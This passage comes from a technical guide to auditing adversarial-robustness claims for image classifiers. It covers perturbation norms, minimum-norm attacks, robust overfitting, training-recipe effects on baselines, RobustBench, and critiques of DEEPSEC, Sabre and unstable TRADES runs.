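A ranking under one norm can reverse under another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (July 2026) attacked two CIFAR-10 networks from the same code library, one trained against ℓ2 attacks and the other against ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ2-trained network led by 70.3% to 59.3% under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but trailed by 29.6% to 51.0% under the ℓ∞ norm at 8/255.

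No conversion factor can fix this, because neither budget contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. Changing every one of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of

$$\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

which is about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But an attacker with the ℓ2 budget may spend all of it on one pixel value and change it by 0.5, which is 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

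A mismatch in pixel scale is harder to notice. Budgets such as 8/255 assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1, but many programs then normalise the image by subtracting the average value and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. If the attack adds 8/255 after this step, the real change to a pixel is only about 2/255. Under AutoAttack, the ARoW network trained at 8/255 had 50.37% accuracy at 8/255 and 69.02% at 4/255. Its accuracy at 2/255 could only be higher, so the mistake would overstate its robust accuracy by at least 18.65 points. If the mistake affected only the new defence, most of those points would appear as a gain. If it affected both models, they would be compared at 2/255 instead of 8/255.

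Rounding 8/255 to 0.031 has a much smaller effect. The rounded budget is 7.905/255, which is 0.095/255 less. Between 6/255 and 8/255, the same ARoW network lost 4.75 points for every 1/255, so testing at 0.031 would raise its score by about 0.45 points. That hardly matters for a nine-point lead, but ARoW leads TRADES by only 1.24 points at 8/255. Rounding the budget for only one of the two methods could produce more than a third of a lead that size.

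### Minimum-norm attacks

An attack such as PGD searches within a fixed budget, so it has to be run again for every point on the curve. Dong and colleagues ran such attacks repeatedly, using a binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded on each image. A minimum-norm attack, such as AutoAttack's FAB, looks directly for the smallest change that causes an error. One run estimates the size of that change, d(x), for every image, and counting how many estimates exceed each ε gives the whole curve. As with any attack, the resulting curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

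Different minimum-norm attacks do best on different images, so Scionis and colleagues ran seven and kept the smallest change that any of them found for each image. The runs included restarts and attacks aimed at particular wrong classes. One of the seven is their own version of Auto-PGD, which shrinks its budget after a success and enlarges it after a failure. They call the combined curve the attack frontier, and it is the lowest estimate these runs can give.

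Running everything takes a lot of compute, so they built smaller sets step by step. At each step, they added whichever run, or extension of a run, brought the measured curve closest to the frontier for the compute it used. They chose the sets on 17 published defences and tested them on 13 others. To compare the sets with AutoAttack, they ran AutoAttack at ten perturbation budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines.

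| Norm | Whole curve: at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack | Standard budget: accuracy no higher than AutoAttack's | Average difference at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 defences | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The table gives results for the largest of the new sets. The whole-curve comparison slightly favours these sets because it approximates AutoAttack's curve with straight lines between measured points. The true curve sags below those lines, so AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, which most defence papers use, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger. The new sets are most useful under ℓ2, where they lowered one ImageNet model's measured accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%.

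All the attacks in the collection follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues say that it therefore cannot faithfully test defences that mask them.

If an attack that takes little compute puts the new defence's curve below the baseline's curve from the full set of attacks, the auditor can reject the new defence without running the rest, since further attacks cannot raise its curve. The ranking holds only for that set of attacks, because a stronger one might lower the baseline's curve too.

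### The case for a fixed budget

A fixed budget lets a public leaderboard rank models even when their curves cross. It also stops authors from choosing, after the fact, the ε at which their method looks best, and it means that a defence is tested against what its authors claimed. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack must stay within the norm and budget stated for the defence. An adversarial example outside those limits may be worth publishing, but it does not break the defence.

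Scionis and colleagues reply that a single budget can hide large differences. They recomputed AutoAttack's ranking of 20 CIFAR-10 defences at ten budgets, and under ℓ2, 17 of the defences moved by at least five places. One defence, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, led another, trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, by 71.1% to 58.9% at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but fell behind it at larger budgets.

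They propose ranking defences by the area under the whole curve. They divide it by the area for an imaginary model that matches, on each image, the most robust defence in the group. The result, the Defense Optimality Index, needs no chosen ε, but it does involve a choice. The area under a robustness curve equals the average of d(x) over the test images:

$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = \text{average of } d(x)$$

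The index therefore ranks defences by the average size of the smallest successful change. An image that withstands a change of 32/255 counts as much as four that withstand 8/255, even if no realistic attacker could make the larger change without being noticed.

How much a single perturbation budget distorts the ranking depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack's scores at 8/255 rank the 20 CIFAR-10 defences in almost the same order as the index, and no defence moves more than two places. Under ℓ2, a defence trained against ℓ1 attacks moves from 14th at the standard budget to third on the index. Using a single budget therefore has little effect on a leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, but it can make one for ℓ2 attacks misleading.

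Carlini and colleagues insist on the stated budget, but they also ask authors to publish the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. An auditor can use both, testing whether the claim is true at the stated norm and budget and then using the curve to see how far it extends. If the new defence leads the baseline at 8/255 but trails it at 6/255, the paper may claim a gain at 8/255 but not greater robustness in general.

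## Older defences retrained under the same recipe

TRADES kept its nine-point lead over the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues under AutoAttack, but the two teams had also used different training recipes. When other researchers later trained both defences with the same recipe, the lead shrank to about one or two points.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers usually don't get worse on new images with longer training, so people tend to keep the last version. Rice and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks do get worse. They ran PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) and reduced the learning rate, the size of each weight update, after epochs 100 and 150. Robust error on the test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4% by the end, although the loss on attacked training images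 kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and saw it on every dataset they tried.

| Dataset and budget | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers), ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

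The remedy is early stopping, or keeping the checkpoint (saved version) from before the decline. Researchers who stop their new defence early but train the baseline to the end could report a gain of about eight points on CIFAR-10 even if the two methods were identical.

The original TRADES comparison was uneven because the TRADES code stops one epoch after reducing the learning rate, while Mądry and colleagues trained to the end. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%, close to the 51.4% of PGD adversarial training.

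Comparing the early-stopped PGD-trained network's 43.2% error with the published 43.4% for TRADES slightly understates the baseline's performance, because Rice and colleagues used a somewhat stronger attack than the TRADES paper did. Under the TRADES paper's attack, the PGD-trained network's error was 42.3%, which is 1.1 points lower than the TRADES network's. Under the stronger attack, the TRADES network's error rose to 45.0%, leaving the PGD-trained network 1.8 points lower.

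They had chosen the PGD-trained checkpoint by its error on the test images, which favours it because the lowest of many scores is partly luck. To measure this advantage, they trained a smaller network and chose its checkpoint using 1,000 training images held back as a validation set. That checkpoint had a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images. Choosing on the test set therefore lowered the error by about 0.2 points here, too little to explain the result. An auditor should still use a validation set, because a method whose accuracy fluctuates more during training gains more from a lucky checkpoint.

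Early stopping also changes how other techniques compare. Rice and colleagues combined adversarial training with mixup, which trains on blends of two images, and separately with a stronger penalty on large weights. At the end of training, the robust errors were 49.1% with mixup and 55.2% with the penalty. At their best checkpoints, they were 46.3% and 46.4%, about the same as plain adversarial training. A technique that only slows overfitting can therefore look like a better defence when models are compared at the end of training. Only extra training data clearly beat early stopping, lowering the error to 40.2%.

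### Weight decay and the lead of TRADES

TRADES had already stopped early, so early stopping cannot explain how the baseline overtook it. This puzzle prompted Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, to compare the training settings of 21 published methods for CIFAR-10. Training ran for 30 to 300 epochs, with initial learning rates from 0.01 to 0.3 and batch sizes from 32 to 256. Only TRADES and the method of Rice and colleagues stopped training early.

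Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, also varied. Four methods set it to 0.0001, nine to 0.0002 and eight to 0.0005. Papers seldom discuss this choice, but it had a large effect when Pang and colleagues varied it alone. They used PGD adversarial training on a Wide ResNet, a common image network, with 34 layers and ten times the normal width. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under PGD-10 from 49.45% to 56.60%, and under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. Clean accuracy changed only from 85.87% to 86.07%, so it would have given a reviewer no reason to suspect the baseline.

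TRADES used a weight decay of 0.0002, and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for their baseline. Pang and colleagues trained both defences at both values. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the architecture and the other settings they studied held fixed.

| Weight decay | PGD adversarial training | TRADES | Lead of TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% | +2.22 |
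| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% | +1.64 |

TRADES leads in both rows. If TRADES has the higher weight decay and the baseline has the lower, the lead grows to 5.11 points. If the values are swapped, as in Rice and colleagues' comparison, the baseline leads by 1.25 points. Early stopping had given TRADES an advantage over the 2017 baseline, and weight decay then gave the 2020 baseline an advantage over TRADES, so neither comparison measured the effect of the TRADES penalty.

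Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result independently in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They stopped training early for both PGD adversarial training and TRADES, and attacked the models with parts of AutoAttack and another targeted attack. Ten runs of PGD adversarial training averaged 50.80% accuracy under attack (standard deviation 0.23 points), and TRADES scored 51.91%. With extra training images, the scores were 58.41% and 59.45%. They present these results as a correction to Rice and colleagues' suggestion that plain adversarial training does as well as newer methods.

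Even this small lead may partly reflect a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. TRADES lost about two points of clean accuracy in both studies. When Gowal and colleagues trained the baseline with a slightly larger perturbation budget of 9.6/255, its robust accuracy rose to 51.81%, practically level with TRADES. Its clean accuracy was 83.60%, against 82.74% for TRADES. This worked less well with extra data, where the larger budget raised the baseline's robust accuracy only to 58.77%.

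Other settings had effects as large as many claimed gains. On a smaller network, Pang and colleagues found that replacing the usual optimiser (the rule for updating weights) with Adam, a popular alternative, lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.51% to 44.04%. Using 512 images per update instead of 128 lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 53.58% to 50.69%, but raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back up to 53.36%. Changing one setting to match another paper can therefore weaken a baseline unless related settings change too. Pang and colleagues caution that these findings may not carry over to other datasets.

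Retraining can also produce a baseline weaker than the original, without any obvious mistake. At a budget of 0.031, the published TRADES network scores 53.08% under AutoAttack, but Pang and colleagues' copy with the original weight decay scored 51.85%. With a higher weight decay, their copies averaged 54.28% over five training runs, 2.4 points above the first copy but only 1.2 above the published network. An auditor should report both the retrained copy and the published network, and use the stronger one as the baseline.

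### Network size and training data

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks to find out how much robustness known methods could achieve. Their standard network was a Wide ResNet with 28 layers at ten times the normal width, and its score of 50.80% is the baseline for each change in the table.

| Single change to PGD adversarial training | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500,000 extra images | +7.61 |
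| Larger network (34 layers, twenty times the normal width) | +2.11 |
| Averaging the weights over training | +1.41 |
| Replacing the loss with that of TRADES | +1.11 |
| Training budget of 9.6/255 | +1.01 |
| Smoother activation function (SiLU) | +0.80 |

The extra images had a larger effect than all the other changes in the table combined, though training with them also involved larger batches and a different schedule. They came from a large web collection, and an ordinary classifier supplied their labels. The result also depended on which images Gowal and colleagues selected and how many they used. Choosing 500,000 images with a different classifier gave 59.12% instead of 58.41%, while using 200,000 gave 57.29% and a million gave 58.89%. Two papers that both report "extra data" may therefore have different baselines.

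A network's shape can matter even when training time is equal. A deeper, narrower network beat a shallower, wider one by 0.96 points, although both took about five hours to train. Matching the baseline by number of weights or training time is therefore only approximate, and using the same architecture is safer.

Combining TRADES with weight averaging, SiLU and a much larger network raised the score to 57.20% without extra data. Adding extra data and adjusting how training used it raised the score to 65.88%. These results beat the previous records by 3.46 and 6.35 points without a new kind of defence. If the same changes had accompanied a new loss function, the new loss would have seemed responsible for the whole improvement in a comparison with the older published networks.

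### Retrained networks still need strong attacks

A shared recipe controls for training settings but not for slack. Pang and colleagues showed this with a technique from friendly adversarial training, which ends each training attack soon after the image fools the network. They tried three schedules for the technique on a small network and kept the rest of the recipe fixed.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
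|---|---|---|---|
| Full length | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Stopped early (range over three schedules) | 85.67–86.56% | 52.65–53.22% | 45.96–46.60% |

Under PGD-10, the weaker training attack seems to add three to four points of clean accuracy while reducing robustness by less than one point, but under AutoAttack the reduction is 1.9 to 2.6 points. PGD-10 overestimates robustness more for networks trained with weakened attacks, and even a carefully controlled training recipe would not have exposed this.

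Gowal and colleagues found a larger gap with MART, a 2020 defence that gives more weight to training images the network gets wrong. One large network trained with MART and extra data scored 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under their stronger attacks. They conclude that the attack used to choose checkpoints on the validation set should also be strong. Using PGD-20 to choose among twenty checkpoints may select the one that hinders PGD-20 most rather than the most robust one.

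*Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compares two ways of training a network to keep images far from its decision boundary. The simple method, published in 2018, estimates the distance with a single linear approximation. The complex one, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART, 2023), searches for the nearest boundary point with FAB and calculates more accurately how the distance changes with the network's weights. DyART's published results also used weight averaging and ten million synthetic images. Brooks and colleagues left out both additions, trained the two methods on the same architecture, and added DyART's other components to the simple method one by one.

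The table gives the most robust network found for each method, as measured by Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Burn-in is an initial period of ordinary training. The exponential loss penalises short distances to the boundary more heavily.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple method | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
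| Simple method with burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| Simple method with burn-in and exponential loss | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

With burn-in and the exponential loss added, the simple method beats DyART by nearly 16 points under Auto-PGD alone and keeps almost 11 points more clean accuracy, but it has practically no robustness under AutoAttack. Brooks and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the Auto-PGD column that the two additions greatly improve robustness. For the simple method, the AutoAttack column shows that they widened the gap between the robustness measured by Auto-PGD and by AutoAttack.

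The simple method's formula is a possible cause. It estimates distance by dividing the gap between two logits by the size of the gap's gradient, and it treats the divisor as constant during training. The network can then lower its loss just by making the logits larger, which may saturate the softmax and stall cross-entropy attacks. Brooks and colleagues did not test this explanation, but running the same attack on rescaled logits would test it.

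The comparison does not include PGD adversarial training either. The results therefore show that DyART is more robust than the simple method, but not whether it improves on the usual baseline under this recipe.

### RobustBench as a store of checked baselines

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so an auditor may first want networks whose accuracy others have already checked. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a leaderboard built partly for this purpose. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted network. Submissions need a public paper and, except for temporary entries marked as unverified, a copy of the network. If another attack reduces a network's accuracy further, the leaderboard lists that result alongside AutoAttack's.

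Besides defences that make random choices, the maintainers exclude those whose gradients are mostly zero and those that run an optimisation for each prediction, because standard attacks work poorly on them. They also flag a network if Square Attack lowers its accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. They introduced the flag because of a network with a published accuracy of 52.4% but an accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack. Restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered that accuracy to 7.40%.

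A library called the Model Zoo contains more than 80 of the networks and loads any of them with two lines of code, which helps an auditor test attack code on many defences. Before RobustBench, people often tested new attacks only on the networks of Mądry and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may have become too closely fitted to those two.

In 2021, the highest AutoAttack score at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 was 66.58%, from a very large Wide ResNet trained with extra data. Gowal and colleagues' network was second, and both used variants of adversarial training. Scores have since passed 70%. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tests an automated evaluation tool on ten RobustBench models, treats a 2023 network with 70.69% as the state of the art, although Boytsov and colleagues had listed a slightly higher score in 2024. The leaderboard snapshot in *VanillaBench*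 (2026) contains 98 networks for this budget, none published after 2024, so an auditor of a recent defence may not find its closest competitors there.

RobustBench ranks trained networks, so a higher rank may be weak evidence of a better defence. Gowal and colleagues' best network uses the same loss as the original TRADES network but scores almost 13 points higher, because it is larger and has extra training data, weight averaging and a different activation function. Croce and colleagues mark entries that use extra data and list each architecture, so an auditor can filter for similar networks. The auditor cannot use this filter to match weight decay, length of training or the amount of tuning.

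The leaderboard is therefore most useful for checking attack code and for setting a score that a retrained baseline should reach. An auditor still has to train both the baseline and the new method to find out whether a new loss function works.

### Equal tuning effort

Retuning only the baseline is unfair too. An auditor who spends a month improving PGD adversarial training and then compares it with the new defence's published score has reversed the original bias. Pang and colleagues' best-known result has this weakness. Their retrained TRADES reached 54.39% and led the AutoAttack ranking of its day for networks trained without extra data, 0.65 points ahead of the next entry. But the other entries kept their old settings, and at least two used the lower weight decay that had held TRADES back. The result therefore shows that the community had underestimated TRADES, but not that TRADES was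 better than its rivals.

Giving every method the same settings does not fully solve the problem, because a setting can suit one method more than another, and a recipe developed on the baseline may favour it. Pang and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 for four methods on the same architecture. AutoAttack accuracy rose by 3.47 points for PGD adversarial training and 2.89 for TRADES, but by only 1.42 and 1.07 for two faster forms of adversarial training.

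Tuning each method with equal effort addresses both objections. The auditor gives each method the same number of trials over the same range of shared settings, then uses the same validation set and strong attack to choose each method's best network. The chosen settings may differ between methods. The auditor evaluates only the chosen networks on the test set.

The number of trials matters because the best of many results is higher than a typical one. Suppose that randomly chosen settings give robust accuracies that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n trials then exceeds the average by

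$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(A_1,\dots,A_n)\big] - \mathbb{E}[A] = c_n\,\sigma, \qquad c_1 = 0,\quad c_5 \approx 1.16,\quad c_{20} \approx 1.87$$

If scores vary across settings with a standard deviation of σ = 2 points, an author who compares the best of twenty settings for the new defence with a single setting for the baseline can expect the new defence to lead by about 3.7 points, even if the two methods are equally good. If both get twenty settings and their scores vary equally, the expected lead is zero.

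"Equal effort" can mean equal numbers of trials or equal computing time, and the two differ when one defence is slower to train. Brooks and colleagues swept learning rate, batch size and the weight of the distance term for the simple method. DyART took so much computing time that they limited each trial in the first round of its search to three epochs of its loss, and they copied its special settings from the original paper, which had used other architectures. An unequal search is a problem mainly when the method with more tuning wins. Here the simple method had more tuning, but DyART still won clearly under AutoAttack, so more tuning for DyART could only have strengthened that conclusion.

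Some defences have settings that the baseline lacks. TRADES, for example, has β, which PGD adversarial training does not, so TRADES has more to search in the same number of trials. This disadvantage seems fair, since anyone adopting the defence would also have to tune the extra setting. But the auditor should then allow the baseline to vary its training budget, because that also shifts the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

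An auditor who cannot run a full search can train four networks, using each method's own recipe and then the other's. If the new defence leads under both recipes, its lead probably does not come from the recipe, provided that the lead holds under a strong attack and does not come at the expense of clean accuracy. If each method wins only when it has the better recipe, the claimed component has little effect. When the recipes differ in weight decay, TRADES leads under both, by 2.22 and 1.64 points, but it loses about two points of clean accuracy in each case.

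## Comparisons that used a faulty or broken baseline

Tuning changes the score of a correctly built baseline by a few points, but a mistake in building, reporting or choosing the baseline can shift a comparison by tens of points. A stronger attack on the new defence will not reveal such a mistake.

### PGD adversarial training in DEEPSEC

Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) presented *DEEPSEC*, a platform for comparing attacks and defences under one interface. They reimplemented many published methods and tested them on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A platform like this saves other researchers from retraining baselines, so a mistake in it can spread to every paper that reuses its code or numbers.

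Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, found that the platform's PGD adversarial training departed from the method of Mądry and colleagues in three ways. Ling and colleagues, who created DEEPSEC, trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images instead of attacked images alone, trained for 20 epochs instead of 83, and used a small network, although Mądry and colleagues had stressed that the defence needs a large one. Their results placed PGD adversarial training below a simpler and weaker form, which they marked as the best defence on CIFAR-10. Other researchers had found the opposite order when they attacked the two defences directly.

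Carlini has reason to say only that these departures "possibly" caused the wrong ranking. In an early draft, Carlini specifies that the 83 epochs are for the MNIST network, so this difference alone does not explain a ranking on CIFAR-10. Mixing in clean images may not matter much either. When Mosbach and colleagues compared the two kinds of training, robust accuracy under their strongest attack differed by less than one point on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

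The evaluation had other faults that could have reversed the order of the defences even with a correct baseline. Ling and colleagues created adversarial images by attacking an undefended network, then tested every defended network on the same images. This measures how well attacks transfer, although they described the test as white-box. They also ranked defences by average accuracy over many attacks. A defence that stops nine attacks completely and always fails against a tenth would average 90%, but an attacker would use the tenth.

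For each attack, the evaluation included only the images that had fooled the undefended network. One targeted attack appeared to succeed 39% of the time against PGD adversarial training, and its stronger, iterative version only 16.3% of the time. But the weaker attack was tested on 134 images and the stronger one on 1,000, so they fooled the defended network on about 52 and 163 images respectively.

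The platform's attacks were also too weak. Its fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack, had a reported success rate of 30.4% on the undefended MNIST network at ε = 0.3, but Carlini's version reached 66% on the same network. Its PGD attack had a reported success rate of 82.4%, which fails the undefended-model control. Earlier work had found 100%.

Ling and colleagues gave no error bars. Carlini ran their FGSM code 16 times and found a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much variation, two single runs of the same attack would differ by more than about 9.6 points roughly a third of the time.

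Carlini presented the critique as a poster at the conference that had accepted DEEPSEC and reported the FGSM discrepancy on the code's public issue tracker. Ling and colleagues do not mention the critique in their description of the project. They write there that they rebuilt all the code for better readability and adaptability, but it is unclear whether they corrected the baseline. Carlini examined four attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each. He did not review the other defences, so his critique does not establish whether their scores are correct.

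### The baseline figure in the Sabre paper

Sabre, a defence that Diallo and Patras presented at the same conference in 2024, filters each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. According to Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, the Sabre paper reported 30% accuracy for PGD adversarial training on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where the accepted figure is about 90%. With the reported baseline, a new defence with perfect accuracy would show a gain of 70 points instead of about 10.

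Sabre's creators replied that they had used a public implementation of adversarial training and had trained with seven PGD steps instead of 40. This could explain a large drop, because seven steps of 0.01, a usual step size for MNIST, move a pixel by at most 0.07. That is less than a quarter of the budget, so the network would rarely train on the most damaging images. Seven steps are standard on CIFAR-10, but the usual step size there is 2/255, so the attack can move a pixel by up to 14/255, which exceeds the budget of 8/255. The reply does not give the step size used, so this explanation is untested. Even if it is right, the figure comes from a weakened version of the baseline, and beating that version does not show an improvement on the defence that Mądry and colleagues published.

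The score for Sabre, the new defence, was also wrong, by even more. Its claimed accuracy was 92.66% at ε = 0.5, a budget large enough to turn any image solid grey. On a dataset of spoken commands, its accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under the PGD-20 attack. Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 a published checklist and a screenshot of the paper, and it identified both anomalies, which he then confirmed.

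Sabre's creators replied that the filter acts more strongly when it detects more noise, which could raise accuracy under attack. They accepted the argument about grey images in theory, but said it did not guarantee that any attack would find such images. But an attacker can make a grey image without searching for one.

Carlini then attacked four successive versions of the code, changing one line each time.

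| Version of Sabre | CIFAR-10 accuracy under the creators' attack | Carlini's change to the attack | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93%, as published | Use the filter's real gradient instead of a substitute | 0% |
| Pixels rounded to one decimal place | Not given | Use a substitute for the rounding step's gradient | 0% |
| Inputs rounded to eight levels | 90% | Ignore the rounding while searching | 0% |
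| No rounding | 100% | Step in the opposite direction | 4% |

The substitute gradient in the original code treats the filter as if it left the image unchanged. Athalye and colleagues devised this technique for operations without a usable derivative. Sabre's filter already had one, so the substitute discarded useful information and should have been removed. In the second version, the rounding function had a derivative, but its sign was wrong almost everywhere, so each attack step moved away from the adversarial examples. The attack on this version did need a substitute gradient.

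On MNIST, the second version of Sabre rounded every pixel to black or white, and Carlini's attack succeeded 21% of the time. In 2017, other researchers had reported a 13% attack success rate against a network protected by this rounding alone. The comparison suggests that Sabre's filter added no protection beyond the rounding and may have made the rounding less effective, although the two networks were trained differently.

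Sabre's creators accepted that the first attack reduced accuracy to 0%. According to Carlini, they then said that rounding had always been part of the defence, and later that the version without rounding matched their original experiments. He found that the last version could not reproduce the published results, because PGD left accuracy at 100% instead of 93%. They answer his criticisms of the paper in the reply he prints in full, but do not discuss his attacks, so the account of the later exchanges is his alone. However, anyone can check a one-line change to public code.

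### Defensive distillation and single-step training as baselines

The Sabre comparison also included ME-Net, which Tramèr and colleagues had broken in 2020. Sabre's creators said they knew this and chose ME-Net because it resembles Sabre and scores well under its original evaluation. But a high score is no reason to use a defence as a baseline if others have since improved on the attack behind it. Carlini notes that ME-Net and Sabre hid their gradients in very similar ways, so ME-Net would have been more useful for testing the attack used on Sabre.

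Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, handled a broken baseline more carefully. They proposed training with a penalty on the gradient that attackers use:

$$\min_\theta \ \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2 \Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is large when a small change to the input would change the loss a lot. Their two baselines were defensive distillation at T = 50 and adversarial training with FGSM at ε = 0.3, with the adversarial training loss averaged over clean and attacked images. They tested small networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST (letters in different typefaces).

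Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledged that Carlini and Wagner had broken defensive distillation by accounting for its saturated softmax. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's own tests on MNIST and notMNIST, FGSM often left images unchanged when attacking distilled networks, because the networks' gradients had vanished. But images made by attacking other networks did fool the distilled ones. They concluded that distilled networks generally did no better than undefended ones and often did worse.

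Beating defensive distillation therefore shows little more than beating an undefended network would. If a defence scores below distillation under FGSM, the comparison shows nothing, since the attack may never have altered the distilled network's images. Distillation was still useful in this experiment as a test of the attack, because it showed that an FGSM score alone could be meaningless and that the evaluation needed transferred images or another loss.

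FGSM adversarial training provides some protection, so it is a harder baseline to beat, but it trains the network against only single-step attacks. A network can learn to resist these and still fail against a longer attack, as one single-step method did in the *Make Some Noise* experiments. Beating this baseline shows that a new method is better than one fast form of adversarial training, but not how it compares with PGD adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues published in the same year.

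Gradient regularisation did not clearly win even this comparison. On adversarial images transferred from other networks, adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the perturbation size used in its training, and gradient regularisation was generally better beyond that. Ross and Doshi-Velez wrote that networks with gradient regularisation "seem vulnerable" under direct attack. They also chose λ for accuracy on transferred FGSM images while keeping the settings of both baselines fixed, which favoured gradient regularisation in the test where it did best.

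A better-controlled comparison in the same paper is between adversarial training with and without the gradient penalty. On SVHN, the combination was the most robust to direct FGSM attacks, which suggests that the penalty improves single-step adversarial training. Further experiments would be needed to show whether it also improves PGD training, and whether the gain holds against an attack with more steps.

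Ross and Doshi-Velez also asked eleven people to judge adversarial images. On MNIST, participants thought the attacker's chosen digit was the most plausible label for 16.4% of images aimed at networks with gradient regularisation, 2.0% for ordinary networks and 0% for distilled ones. This suggests an attacker had to alter the digits more meaningfully to fool the regularised networks. The study did not include adversarially trained networks, so it cannot show an advantage over them, as Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledge.

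### TRADES runs that mask gradients

Even a sound, correctly implemented method can produce a misleading baseline in a single training run. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks with identical settings but different random seeds. The table compares two of their runs on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255, with β = 3.

| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
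|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network scores higher both with and without the PGD-10 attack, so anyone who tested only with PGD-10 would prefer it. But Square Attack, which uses no gradients, causes far more errors in this network than PGD does, a sign of gradient masking. Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. They then trained ten networks on CIFAR-100 at each of several settings and counted the unstable runs.

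| β | Batch 128, learning rate 0.01 | Batch 128, learning rate 0.05 | Batch 128, learning rate 0.1 | Batch 256, learning rate 0.1 | Batch 512, learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Instability was more likely with a smaller β, smaller batches or a higher learning rate, and it also varied by dataset. With batches of 256, Li and colleagues found one unstable run in six on CIFAR-10 at β = 1 and none in six at β = 3 or β = 6. On Tiny ImageNet, two of three runs were unstable at β = 1, all three at β = 3, and none at β = 6.

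These frequencies probably overstate the risk in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, whereas most researchers lower it during training. When they lowered it after epochs 100 and 150 on CIFAR-100, all three runs at β = 1 were still unstable, but none of the three runs at β = 3 or the three at β = 6 were. Such small samples leave room for doubt, though, because even if 39% of runs were unstable, six runs would all be regular about 5% of the time.

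Li and colleagues conclude that plain TRADES is not a fully trustworthy baseline for multi-class problems without the proposed remedy. Their evidence supports this for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet at low β. It is much weaker for the common comparison on CIFAR-10 at β = 6, where they found no unstable runs and the original TRADES network has held up under AutoAttack.

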